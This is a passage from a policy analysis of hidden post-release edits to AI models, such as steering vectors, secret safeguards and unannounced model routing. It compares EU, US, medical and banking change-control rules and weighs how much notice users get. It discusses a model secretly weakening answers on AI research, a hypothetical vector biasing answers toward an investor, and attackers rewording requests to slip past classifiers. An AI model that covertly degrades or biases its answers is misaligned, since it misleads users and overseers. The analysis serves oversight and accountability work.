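Suppose in December 2026 a large US company adds a hidden steering vector to a frontier model it released in March. When a conversation mentions a cloud company that has invested in the provider, the vector makes the answer more favourable to that company. The provider offers the model in the EU, California and New York, and has signed both the Code of Practice and the accord. An Irish recruitment firm has built a hiring tool on the model, which now ranks the investor's former employees slightly higher.

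| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Binding | Recorded, probably; disclosed to the recruitment firm, arguably | The provider must keep its description of the model current; a bias may count as a limitation |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Recorded, if it changes an entry in the documentation | The edit does not affect systemic risk, so the AI Office gets no new safety report |
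| EU high-risk rules | Binding from 2 December 2027 | None | After that date, the recruitment firm would have to consider a new assessment, if it knew about the edit |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | None, unless the provider's own framework treats the edit as substantial | The edit creates no catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | None | The amended law closely follows California's |
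| White House accord | Voluntary | None so far | The control standards are due on 31 January 2027 |

"Recorded" in the first row means entered in a document that the AI Office may never request. If the AI Office does request it, it can fine the provider if the document is incomplete, but it would first have to suspect that something was missing. The recruitment firm can complain to the AI Office under Article 89, but it would also need a reason to suspect an edit.

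The provider would have to do more if the hidden vector weakened the model's refusals about biological weapons. Under the Code, it would have to reassess the risks before release and send the AI Office an updated report within five business days of completing it. In California, the change would very likely count as a substantial modification, so the provider would need to publish a new summary of its risk assessments. It also could not keep describing the old safeguard as effective. Under SB 53, the provider could still redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets, as long as it described and justified the redactions.

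## What medical and banking regulators already require

The EU AI Act will exempt some changes that a provider planned in advance, but no regulator has yet had to judge such a plan under the Act. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves similar plans for medical devices that contain AI. Medicines inspectors and bank supervisors have also written guidance on changing a model in use, though their most detailed guidance does not cover large language models.

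### Medical devices with approved future changes

A company that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again before it sells the changed version. This is awkward for software that reads scans, because the maker may want to retrain it whenever new data arrive. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve such changes in advance, when it approves the device.

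The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their impact.

Suppose a device flags possible bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might let the maker retrain it on images from new types of scanner, as long as it still catches at least 92% of bleeds in 1,000 scans not used in training. If a retrained version catches 91%, the maker may not release it under the plan. The maker also may not use the plan to train the device to detect tumours.

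In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, heart-ultrasound software that shows the person holding the probe how to move it. Its maker had used a predetermined change control plan to cover future modifications, and the FDA singled out the software in its action plan of January 2021.

The guidance consists of recommendations, but the exemption is law. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the guidance's previous edition, explains that Congress added the exemption to the statute in December 2022. A maker needs no new application for a change consistent with its approved plan, but the FDA can require instructions for using the device safely as it changes, performance standards for the changes, and notification if the device stops working as intended.

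That edition covers both changes that engineers make by hand and changes that software makes automatically, so it is broader than the AI Act's exemption for systems that continue to learn. The FDA's plans are only for changes that would otherwise need a new application. The maker documents smaller changes in its own records.

Many makers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, then according to the transcript the maker must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise each new device could be slightly worse than the last and still be cleared.

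The FDA also discourages broad plans. In a separate 2024 draft guidance for devices in general, quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, it asks for "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated".

### A plan for one kind of edit

No regulator approves such plans for general-purpose language models, so an outside auditor would review the hypothetical plan below. Its limits are examples. It covers edits like number 117 in the sample change record, which made a model refuse to help people open a faulty electronic lock without a key.

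| Part of the plan | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted concepts | Opening a named lock, safe or vehicle without its key, after its maker has announced a flaw |
| Permitted effect | A refusal that mentions the flaw and the expiry date |
| Permitted method | An on-or-off trigger and one refusal vector of length 1, on layers 10 to 20 of Assistant 5.1; no adapters or weight edits |
| Maximum strength | 2.5 |
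| Other limits | Five edits in force at once; 90 days for each |
| Required tests | The edit acts on at least 180 of 200 requests to open the product, at most 10 of 500 harmless questions about it, and none of 30,000 ordinary requests |
| Combined test | With every current edit in place, the model gives its unedited answer whenever no trigger acts |
| Expected impact | Fewer break-ins; less help for locksmiths and for owners who have locked themselves out |
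| Events that end the permission | New model weights; more than 100 wrong actions per million live requests; release of an edit that failed a test; use of the plan for any other concept |

Edit 117's strength, duration and test results are all within these limits. An edit that made answers about a rival's products vaguer would break the first two rules, no matter how well it performed in tests.

The maximum strength limits the size of an edit only if the plan also fixes the length of the vector. At strength 2, the vector (0, 1) adds (0, 2) to the activations, but (0, 3) adds (0, 6). An engineer could therefore triple the change to the activations without changing the strength. Even with both fixed, the same change can have different effects at different layers, so every edit has to pass the tests.

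The permission ends when the model gets new weights, because the engineers extracted the vectors and set the thresholds using the old model's activations. The combined test guards against edits that pass separately but interfere with each other. The plan excludes weight edits and variable-strength steering because a provider could run this test precisely only for edits that are either on or off.

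### Records that keep the old value

An auditor who reviews a plan also needs reliable records of what the provider did under it. The FDA has had a rule for keeping electronic records reliable, 21 CFR Part 11, since 1997. It applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require, such as the test results for a batch of tablets.

Part 11 requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of every operator action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier information. If a technician corrects a tablet's weight from 498 to 489 milligrams, an inspector must still be able to see 498, along with the time of the correction. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let the FDA inspect and copy it. An electronic signature must include the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such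 as authorship or approval.

For a model edit, a similar entry might show that R. Lindqvist changed the strength from 2.0 to 2.4 at 10:12 on 9 November, and that M. Adeyemi signed as approver at 11:40. An investigator looking into a complaint from 8 November would know to test the model at 2.0. If the software had overwritten the old number, the investigator might test the model at 2.4 instead.

Anthropic's public changelog for Claude Fable 5 would not have fully met this standard because it omitted the hidden safeguard's original behaviour. Part 11 doesn't apply to system cards, but applying the same principle would have kept the original wording in the document. Part 11's retention rule also avoids the gap between the AI Act's retention periods for logs and for documentation.

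Part 11 was written with human operators in mind, so it is a better model for the change record than for the trigger log. When a trigger acts on a user's request, no operator has entered or altered anything. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, although companies still had to follow the underlying record-keeping rules.

### Models in medicines factories

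European medicines inspectors have been stricter about models that change in use. Their rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) range from cleaning equipment to the software that rejects damaged tablets. In 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, consulted on a new annex to these rules about AI. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still describes it as a draft.

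PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers "critical" applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only static models, which do not learn during use, and they must always give the same output for the same input. Large language models should not be used in critical applications. When they are used in non-critical applications, a qualified person must be responsible for checking that their output is suitable.

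A steering vector would fall under change control, although it would not make a model dynamic in this sense, because it stays the same once installed. According to the draft, a company should document any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process it serves, and decide whether to test again. It must fully justify any decision not to retest. The same applies to changes in the physical objects that the model examines, such as a new tablet coating. The company should also have effective ways to detect unauthorised changes.

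The draft also requires an expert in the process to describe the data the model will receive, including rare variations, and to set the pass marks before testing starts. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. Staff who have seen the test data should not train the model. If that is impossible, they should train it only alongside a colleague who has not seen the data. The draft discourages test data generated by AI. A reviewer who applied this approach to a model edit would ask for at least some test requests from real users.

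A factory that buys a model from a supplier still has these duties. It must have the documentation available and review it, regardless of who trained and tested the model.

The ban on language models in critical work may not last. In February 2026 industry representatives asked regulators to allow such uses under a strong risk-based framework, according to notes published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency was reassessing the ban and had arranged a workshop for 30 June and 1 July. If the agency relaxes the ban, a factory will need another way to show that a model still behaves as it did in the tests. Keeping the random choices in sampling constant would help, but only while the model and everything around it stayed the same.

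### Banks and the models they buy

US bank supervisors direct their guidance at the banks that deploy models, because they usually have no authority over the companies that supply them. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It was written mainly for statistical models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan.

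SR 11-7 told banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have each one validated, generally by people who did not develop it and had no stake in the result. It popularised the term "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand a model and have enough influence to get it changed. It also told banks to apply the same principles to models they bought and to ask vendors for test results.

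On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps most of these ideas but makes them more flexible. Effective challenge still requires expertise, sufficient independence and the standing to bring about changes, but the quality of a validation now depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its staff. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

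Two passages would suit model edits well. The first covers urgent cases, in which a bank may use a model before validation is complete but should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider limiting its use or watching it more closely. The second covers aggregate risk, which arises when several models depend on the same assumptions or data. A bank that uses one hosted model for complaints, fraud alerts and loan documents faces this risk, since a single edit could affect all three.

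The guidance also covers cases where a vendor withholds its code, data or methods. The bank should still learn how the product works, have it validated and compare its results with actual outcomes. For a credit model, the bank can count how many borrowers defaulted, but an assistant that explains mortgage terms has no outcome that simple to check. If an edit affects one request in 5,000, a monthly review of 300 conversations will usually include none of the affected ones.

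A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC promised a request for information on how banks use them. By June, regulators were asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

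#### The examiners' framework of November 2026

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems (OCC, 2026). It suggests judging a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it. By that standard, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The three-tier proposal for edits follows the same reasoning.

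According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what a system is for and not for, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may do this before deployment and again after a material change. It may also adapt its validation to models that a supplier updates continuously.

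Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. A bank that uses a hosted model can act only on the changes it learns about, a limit that also applies to OWASP's rule on reassessment.

### What would carry over to a general-purpose model

These regimes rely on each model having a defined use. The FDA knows that a device looks for bleeding in brain scans, a factory can describe the tablets its camera will see, and a bank can state which loans a model scores. Nobody can write such a description for a general-purpose model that helps with tax returns, poetry and chemistry homework. A few accuracy figures can show whether retraining improved the brain-scan device, but an edit to a general-purpose model may make it safer for one group of users and less useful for another, and a regulator couldn't judge that trade-off by a single pass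 mark.

Medical and banking rules also rely on someone being able to compare the product before and after a change. The FDA has the evidence from the original application. But when a bank uses a hosted model, the provider holds both versions, so a supervisor cannot examine either one at the bank.

Device makers write change control plans because a plan saves them from applying for approval again. AI providers in the United States generally need no approval to change a model, so a plan would give them extra work and nothing in return.

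The best reply to the first two objections is to approve plans for named classes of edit, not for the whole model. An edit can have a defined use even if the model doesn't. For example, an edit that makes the model refuse to help open a particular lock has a narrow purpose, and a reviewer can write requests to test it. If the edit has an on-or-off trigger, the reviewer can also check that the model's other answers haven't changed. The reviewer would need temporary access to both versions of the model, but wouldn't need a description of everything it can do.

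This works less well for concepts that overlap with others, such as the legal opinions in Lee and colleagues' tests. Anthropic's original safeguard in Fable 5 would have been even harder to plan for, because "frontier LLM development" is hard to separate from ordinary programming and university coursework. The plan would have needed limits on how much the safeguard could reduce the model's help and on how many harmless requests it could affect. Edits that cannot meet such conditions should go through individual review, as should responses to threats that nobody foresaw when writing the plan.

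Customers could give providers a reason to adopt an audited plan for edits. A bank could agree in its contract to accept edits within the plan without repeating its own validation, as long as the provider gave notice before making any other edit. The provider would face fewer repeated reviews, and the bank would know which changes to expect. An auditor paid by the provider is a weaker check than the FDA, which can keep a product off the market, so the bank should also be able to see the test results and end the contract if the provider breaks the plan.

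Few customers could negotiate this alone, and none of the terms Facchini examined guarantee advance notice. Bank regulators, who are already rewriting their guidance on suppliers, could strengthen customers' position. On 11 September 2026, four agencies proposed a replacement for the 2023 guidance. Banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies have extended the comment deadline to 16 December. A bank that wants notice of model edits could ask the agencies to recommend such notice as a standard contract term.

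## What users and business customers are told

AI companies may disclose an edit in a single sentence deep in a 319-page report, or in a message attached to the answer that the edit changed. Most documents they publish describe a model as it was on release day, and companies differ in how well they record the changes they make afterwards.

### From model cards to changelogs

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) that developers publish a short document with every trained model. A card gives the model's date, version and intended use, and how well it performs for different groups of people. One of their two sample cards compared an early and a later version of a classifier that scored online comments for toxicity. The early version tended to score harmless comments as toxic if they contained words such as "gay". A model card can therefore record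 a change, but the format depends on developers releasing each change as a new version and having time to measure it.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and colleagues argued in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a one-time document is not enough for a system that keeps changing after release, such as a recommender that learns from people's clicks. In a Reward Report, the developer states what the system is meant to optimise and what would prompt a revision, logs changes, and keeps the report updated for as long as the system runs. If Anthropic had kept such a report on Claude Fable 5, it would have had to state in advance which results would make it revise the hidden safeguard.

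The large AI companies publish system cards, which are much longer than model cards and usually appear at launch, but updates to them can lag behind changes to the model. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, but did not publish its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) until 27 October. The addendum reported that the update had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

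After the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce later updates and explain their limitations, but its *Model Release Notes*, a dated list of changes, suggest a mixed record. In June 2025 the company withdrew an update to o4-mini within a week and explained that automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. An entry that month on ChatGPT's voice mode listed limitations including unexpected changes in pitch and stray sounds resembling adverts. But the entries for updates to GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and GPT-5.3 Instant in March list only improvements.

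Notice of a change can also come late. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on a problem at two of its settings, because users seemed to prefer faster answers. By mistake it also reduced the time at the Extended setting, which people choose when accuracy matters more than speed. OpenAI restored that setting 25 days later, on 4 February, and the entry explaining the change has the same date.

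Customers may also need to check several lists. OpenAI keeps separate notes for ChatGPT's features (*ChatGPT release notes*) and for business and education customers (*ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*). It also publishes revisions to its Model Spec, which describes how it intends its models to behave. The Model Spec is useful for judging an edit once someone knows about it, but a model's behavior can depart from it in either direction.

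Anthropic's records are also spread out. Its *Release notes* for the Claude apps announce Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 in two sentences, with a link to a blog post. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the same update changed Anthropic's safeguards, so a customer who read only the notes would have missed that change.

Anthropic is more open about system prompts. Willison notes that it publishes current and earlier prompts for its chat apps, though not those for Claude Code or Cowork. Anyone can compare Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt of 15 October 2025 with its replacement of 18 January 2026. In the published prompt for Fable 5, Anthropic mentions "additional safety measures for dual-use capabilities", meaning abilities that serve both harmless and harmful ends. A steering vector would not change this text, and neither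 would a prompt modification if the software added the extra words only to flagged requests.

Google publishes model cards for its Gemini models and a dated changelog for programmers. In May 2025 it released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected the previous preview's name, which ended in the date 03-25, to the new model. Google announced the switch, but programmers who had chosen the dated name to keep the model fixed got a different one. That September, Google introduced names ending in "latest" for people who want automatic updates, and promised two weeks' notice by email before changing the model any of these names refers to.

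All three companies keep dated records of new versions. Their records of changes to safeguards, settings and routing are less complete, and a concept-triggered edit is that kind of change.

### Four levels of notice

A provider that discloses an edit can choose how much to say about it. The examples in the table use edit 117, the invented edit that makes a model refuse to help open a faulty electronic lock.

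| Level of notice | Example | What a user can do with it | What it gives someone trying to get round the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General statement | "We sometimes limit the model's answers" | Trust every answer a little less | Almost nothing |
| List of concepts | "We limit help with opening certain locks" | Take questions about locks elsewhere | The subject to disguise |
| Dated changelog | "Since 2 November, the model refuses to help open this lock" | Connect a change in answers with the edit, and redo earlier work | The date to start looking for a way round |
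| Signal on each affected request | A message with the refusal | Reword the question, appeal or use another tool at once | Feedback on every attempt |

The original Fable 5 system card combined a general statement with one named concept, frontier LLM development, and users had trouble applying it. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), the developer of a small travel app describes training two models of his own, one of which sorts search results. Companies like his now routinely use techniques that were confined to research laboratories a few years ago. If Claude gave him bad advice on this work, he could not tell whether the cause was a mistake by the model, a problem with no solution or the hidden safeguard.

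A list of concepts is more useful if it includes cases close to the boundary. "We limit help with training language models from scratch, but not with fine-tuning a search model" would have answered Ready's question in one line. Anthropic did give examples of what it meant to restrict, such as pretraining systems, but everyone would expect those to be restricted.

A changelog helps users who notice something wrong. For example, a locksmith whose question was answered in October but refused in November could check whether the model had been edited in between, rather than wonder whether she had phrased the question badly. A changelog doesn't help users who have no earlier answer to compare, and users whose answers got subtly worse may never think to check it. Users who suspect nothing will learn of an edit only if there is a signal on the request itself.

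### How the visible safeguard in Fable 5 gives notice

The safeguard that replaced the hidden one uses a classifier to check each request. What happens to a request flagged as frontier LLM development depends on how the user reached the model, according to Section 1.5 of Anthropic's revised card.

The web, desktop and mobile apps pass the request to the latest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) and show the user which model handled it. A user who asks for help with a pretraining system still gets an answer, knows it came from a weaker model and can decide whether the answer is good enough.

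By default, Anthropic's main API blocks the request and returns a reason for the refusal, along with a fixed category label that software can read. Deployers can write their programs to react to the label, for example by sending the request to another company's model or showing the user an explanation. They can also ask Anthropic to switch models automatically, in which case the response records the switch.

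In some other Claude interfaces, fallback is automatic and the customer cannot turn it off. Each time it happens, the software sends a session event, a small machine-readable message. A company could count these events and notice if fallback jumped from two requests a day to 200.

Section 1.5 promises a reason for a switch only to API users, while app users learn which model answered. The API sends its signal to the deployer rather than to the person who typed the question. If a software firm builds a coding assistant on Fable 5 and opts in to automatic fallback, its customers will learn about a switch only if the firm tells them. Anthropic's terms could require firms to do so.

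The signal also does not show when the classifiers have changed. Anthropic wrote that it had favoured robustness and coverage over precision so that it could launch sooner, and that it would make the classifiers more precise later. Each such improvement changes which requests fall back. A user whose request was flagged in June and accepted in August might wrongly conclude that rewording it had made the difference. Request signals therefore work best alongside a changelog that records these changes.

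Visible safeguards annoy people, which is partly why companies are tempted to hide them. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Goldman reported. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, in part because of Anthropic's interventions. But being told about the safeguards helped users, because they knew what they were getting and could choose something else.

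### Unannounced switches at OpenAI

OpenAI announced a plan to change ChatGPT but did not announce when the change started. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), the company wrote that it would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models take longer to answer but had followed safety guidelines more consistently in OpenAI's tests.

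Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models in the middle of conversations. Many were paying subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn the switching off and that it was not very clear when a switch had happened. One user complained of "secret safety routers".

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had begun testing a safety routing system (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said the system routed messages individually, any switch to another model was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Turley described the routing as covering sensitive and emotional topics in general, which is broader than the acute distress OpenAI had mentioned earlier.

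OpenAI had a good reason for the routing, since a person in crisis needs a careful answer more than their favourite model. But telling users about a switch only when they ask is weak notice, because they have to suspect a switch before they ask. The router also handled each message separately, so if someone received a strange reply about a bereavement and then typed "Which model are you?", a different model might answer. ChatGPT could then correctly name the current model but mislead the user about the earlier reply. A small label beside each answer would have avoided this.

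OpenAI kept the routing and first mentioned it in the model release notes on 3 October, when it announced that an improved GPT-5 Instant would take over many of these conversations and give help more quickly. It repeated that ChatGPT would tell anyone who asked which model was active.

A similar thing happened with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in February 2026. A programmer noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and felt different. He turned on detailed logging and found that an older model, GPT-5.2, was answering, according to his post on the forum Hacker News, *Ask HN* (2026). OpenAI's software had correctly identified the model, but in a log that few users open.

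Some Codex users got worse results, apparently because a safeguard moved suspected cybersecurity work to a less capable model. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user quoted a plan to notify people in every version of the tool. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by the end of April the rerouting appeared both in an on-screen notice and in the response log. Vaughan also collected reports of legitimate programming that had set off the safeguard. Those programmers could now at least see why their results had got worse and apply for verified access.

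### The case for keeping a safeguard secret

The best argument for secrecy is that telling honest users when a safeguard acts also tells dishonest ones. Suppose one in five rewordings of a forbidden request gets past a classifier. If the provider announces every refusal, an attacker can have a program reword the request until one version succeeds, which takes five attempts on average. If the provider hides the safeguard, the attacker gets an answer every time and has to work out which answers are good. Checking a large piece of research code could take days.

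Anthropic also argued, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), that a safeguard users cannot probe can be targeted more narrowly and so produce "very few false positives". If this is right, secrecy also protects some honest users, because fewer of them set off the safeguard.

Secrecy is easiest to justify when it is used against people who are copying a model, a point the economist Samuel Hammond has made. A company that practises distillation may collect hundreds of thousands of Claude's answers to train its own model. A refusal helps such a company, because its software can discard the refusal and try again from another account. If Claude's answer is secretly made slightly worse instead, it goes into the training data with the rest, and checking every answer would cost more than most copiers want to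 spend. A copier who is breaking the terms of service also has little claim to be told that the answers were changed.

Other industries accept secrecy of this kind. A British bank that suspects a customer of money laundering has to report it to an outside authority, and its staff can commit a crime by warning the customer. But the authority can judge the suspicion and has a limited time to act on it, whereas the provider of a hidden safeguard alone decides whom to suspect and for how long.

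The argument for secrecy is strongest for distillation, yet Anthropic made its safeguard against distillation visible from the start, as the announcement quoted by Interconnects shows. It hid the safeguard aimed at frontier LLM development. People who do that work include academics, safety researchers and engineers at small firms, and most of them are not copying Claude.

### What a hidden edit costs honest users

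A deliberately weakened answer can do far more harm than a refusal, which delays a user by a few minutes, because the user builds on the answer. Suppose a researcher asks a model to write code for comparing two ways of training a language model, and the safeguard leads it to write a poor version of one. That method does worse in the experiment, so the researcher drops a good idea, or publishes the result and leads others to drop it. No one involved has a reason to check whether the code was deliberately weakened.

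Independent testers face the same difficulty. Someone trying to measure how much Fable 5 could speed up AI development would have tested the weakened model, and might have understated the risk from Fable 5 in their report. Anthropic could have exempted testers it knew about, but then the public would have had to rely on testers Anthropic chose.

This also matters for Anthropic's argument about false positives. Suppose a hidden safeguard acts on 300 out of a million requests, and a cruder, visible one acts on 900. If each of the 600 extra requests wastes a minute of the user's time, users lose ten hours in total. One engineer who spends two working days looking for a fault that the hidden safeguard put into an answer loses 16. These figures are invented, but they show that the number of false positives is a poor measure of harm when one kind wastes so much more time than the other.

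Secrecy about a safeguard also affects people whose requests the safeguard never changes. If a company has hidden one safeguard, a user who gets a poor answer about tax law may wonder whether there is another. Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models and is one of the researchers behind Reward Reports, wrote on his site Interconnects that he could not trust the best model in the world in his own field. He asked why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier that sent AI research requests to a weaker model. Anthropic did that two days later. Lambert welcomed the change but thought it did not fully repair the trust.

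### Whether late or partial disclosure can serve both sides

A provider could delay the notice or publish only totals, to try to keep the protection of secrecy while still informing honest users eventually.

Under delayed notice, the provider would hide an edit for, say, 30 days, then publish it and tell each affected customer which of their requests the edit had affected. The researcher in the example could then rerun the experiment. The notice would help if the harm is reversible, as with a draft paper, but would come too late for code that a company has already sold. Delayed notice also works badly against copiers, because a copier who receives a list of weakened answers can remove them from the training data and undo most of the safeguard's effect. The provider would have to leave suspected copiers out of the notice, so it would never tell any honest customer it wrongly suspected.

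Totals are safer to publish. A provider could report that a safeguard acted on 4,100 requests from 60 organisations in June. This would not help an attacker with wording, but outsiders could see whether the safeguard's use was growing and compare the result with the provider's forecast. Anthropic could have published such a figure beside its estimate of 0.03% of traffic. But Ready could not learn from a total whether his own bad answer was among the 4,100.

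Neither option meets both needs, and combining them would still leave honest users with weakened work until the delay ends. A better compromise is to disclose the safeguard's effect but not its details. Users need to know that an edit affected how the model handled their request and roughly which subject it concerned, but not the threshold, the classifier's score or the words that triggered it.

The provider can then slow down probing in other ways. According to Vaughan, OpenAI escalates its response to repeated flags until Codex sends all of an account's requests to the weaker model. If one rewording in five succeeds, as in the example, an attacker who would lose access after three flagged attempts has a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of getting nothing through. Attackers can open more accounts, but each takes time and may require proof of identity.

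This leaves a small role for secret weakening. A provider might use it against an account if it has separate evidence of large-scale copying, such as thousands of near-identical requests sent day and night. Even then, the provider could close the account instead, and an honest customer would notice the closure and could appeal. Under the three-tier proposal, a secret edit like this would need four approvals, and the provider should have to explain to the fourth approver why closing the account was not enough.

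### What business customers can secure

Deployers usually protect themselves against unwanted changes by version pinning, which means writing the full name of one dated version of the model into their software. When a newer version appears, they test it on saved requests, compare the answers and switch when they are satisfied. *AI Model Version Pinning*, from FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source software for the financial industry, recommends pinning as a way to control upgrades, not to avoid them forever.

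Pinning a model name protects customers less than it seems to. FINOS's *Silent model version, prompt, and deployment drift* lists what a provider may change without telling anyone, including the model's training, its prompts and the API's default settings. Pinning helps most with retraining, but it does not hold constant the safety classifiers or the routing, where a provider would put the trigger for a concept-triggered edit.

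The same model name may also refer to different models for different customers. OpenAI offers special access to its cybersecurity models, and it warns in *Cybersecurity checks* that the model behind a general name can change and depends on the customer's approved access. Two security firms with different approved access could send identical requests to the same name and get answers from different models.

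Pins also expire, because providers retire old models. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice that it would remove o3, but only 30 days for GPT-4.5. When it removed GPT-5.1 in March, existing conversations continued on newer models. These dates applied to ChatGPT, not the API, but they show how much notice periods can vary within one company. A bank that needs six weeks to validate a model would have enough time with 90 days' notice but not with 30.

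Provider contracts could fill some of these gaps, though Facchini found none that guarantees a stable model or advance notice. A useful clause would define a change by its effect on the model's answers, so that edits to steering vectors, classifiers and prompts would count as well as edits to weights. It would give customers perhaps two weeks' notice of a planned change and let them test both the old and new versions and end the contract without penalty. For an emergency edit, the provider could notify customers within a day of releasing it. Since attackers can be customers too, the notice should describe what the edit does but not how it detects a subject.

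Large customers may win such terms. Smaller ones depend on standards, which mostly tell customers what to do with the information they get. Under OWASP's *Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, a deployer should list each hosted model it uses, with the name and version the provider discloses, and any fallback models. It should also log the exact model name returned with each answer, or note that the provider gave none. The programmer who caught Codex switching models did so by reading this field. The field would not have revealed a hidden steering vector, because the model name would have stayed the same.

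HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, requires them to document, test and approve changes to their AI models before deployment. A company that upgrades to a newer version of an outside model must also obtain and review the release notes. Reviewing the notes is a good habit, but the requirement depends on the customer choosing to upgrade. If the provider edits a model already in use, the customer has nothing to approve and may have no notes to read. HITRUST also allows a company to treat the requirement as inapplicable if it has deployed no new model or version in the past year. A hospital that pinned one version for 13 months could qualify for this exemption, even if the provider had changed its safeguards ten times.

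### Who answers to the end user

Suppose a bank's assistant helps customers dispute card payments. The provider edits the model to avoid legal advice, and the assistant stops mentioning that a dispute must be filed within 120 days. A customer misses the deadline and loses £900.

The customer will rightly complain to the bank, because her contract is with the bank and she may never have heard of the provider. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own words, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. No one alleged that a supplier had altered the chatbot, and the decision does not bind other courts.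 Still, a deployer would struggle to persuade most customers that they should bear the consequences of an edit it knew nothing about.

The bank can then try to recover the £900 from the provider under their contract. If the provider promised only that the service would be available, it kept its promise, because the assistant answered every question. If it promised notice of any change that affects answers, it broke that promise on Monday morning.

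The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give some injured people a direct claim. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and a maker cannot escape liability for a defect caused by its own software update. This could help a patient harmed by a medical app after an edit, but not the bank's customer, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

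A deployer can also be held responsible for the behaviour of its users. When OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity on its API, it may suspend the deployer's access to the models concerned, and the deployer's software receives the error code "cyber_policy". If the deployer has given each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, one user's requests can cause everyone who uses the product to lose access to those models.

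The bank has no such code when an edit is hidden. It can see that the assistant stopped mentioning the deadline, but its own staff might have caused that by changing a prompt or a document the assistant reads. The provider holds the change record and the trigger log, and has a financial reason not to volunteer them. Unless the contract gives it access to both, the bank has to prove from the assistant's answers alone that someone changed the model.

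## How outsiders can detect an undisclosed edit

A customer who suspects a hidden edit usually has only the model's answers as evidence. In November 2026, several developers cited such answers when they accused Anthropic's Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning work. Anthropic denied it, and nobody outside the company could prove either side right.

### The accusations against Claude

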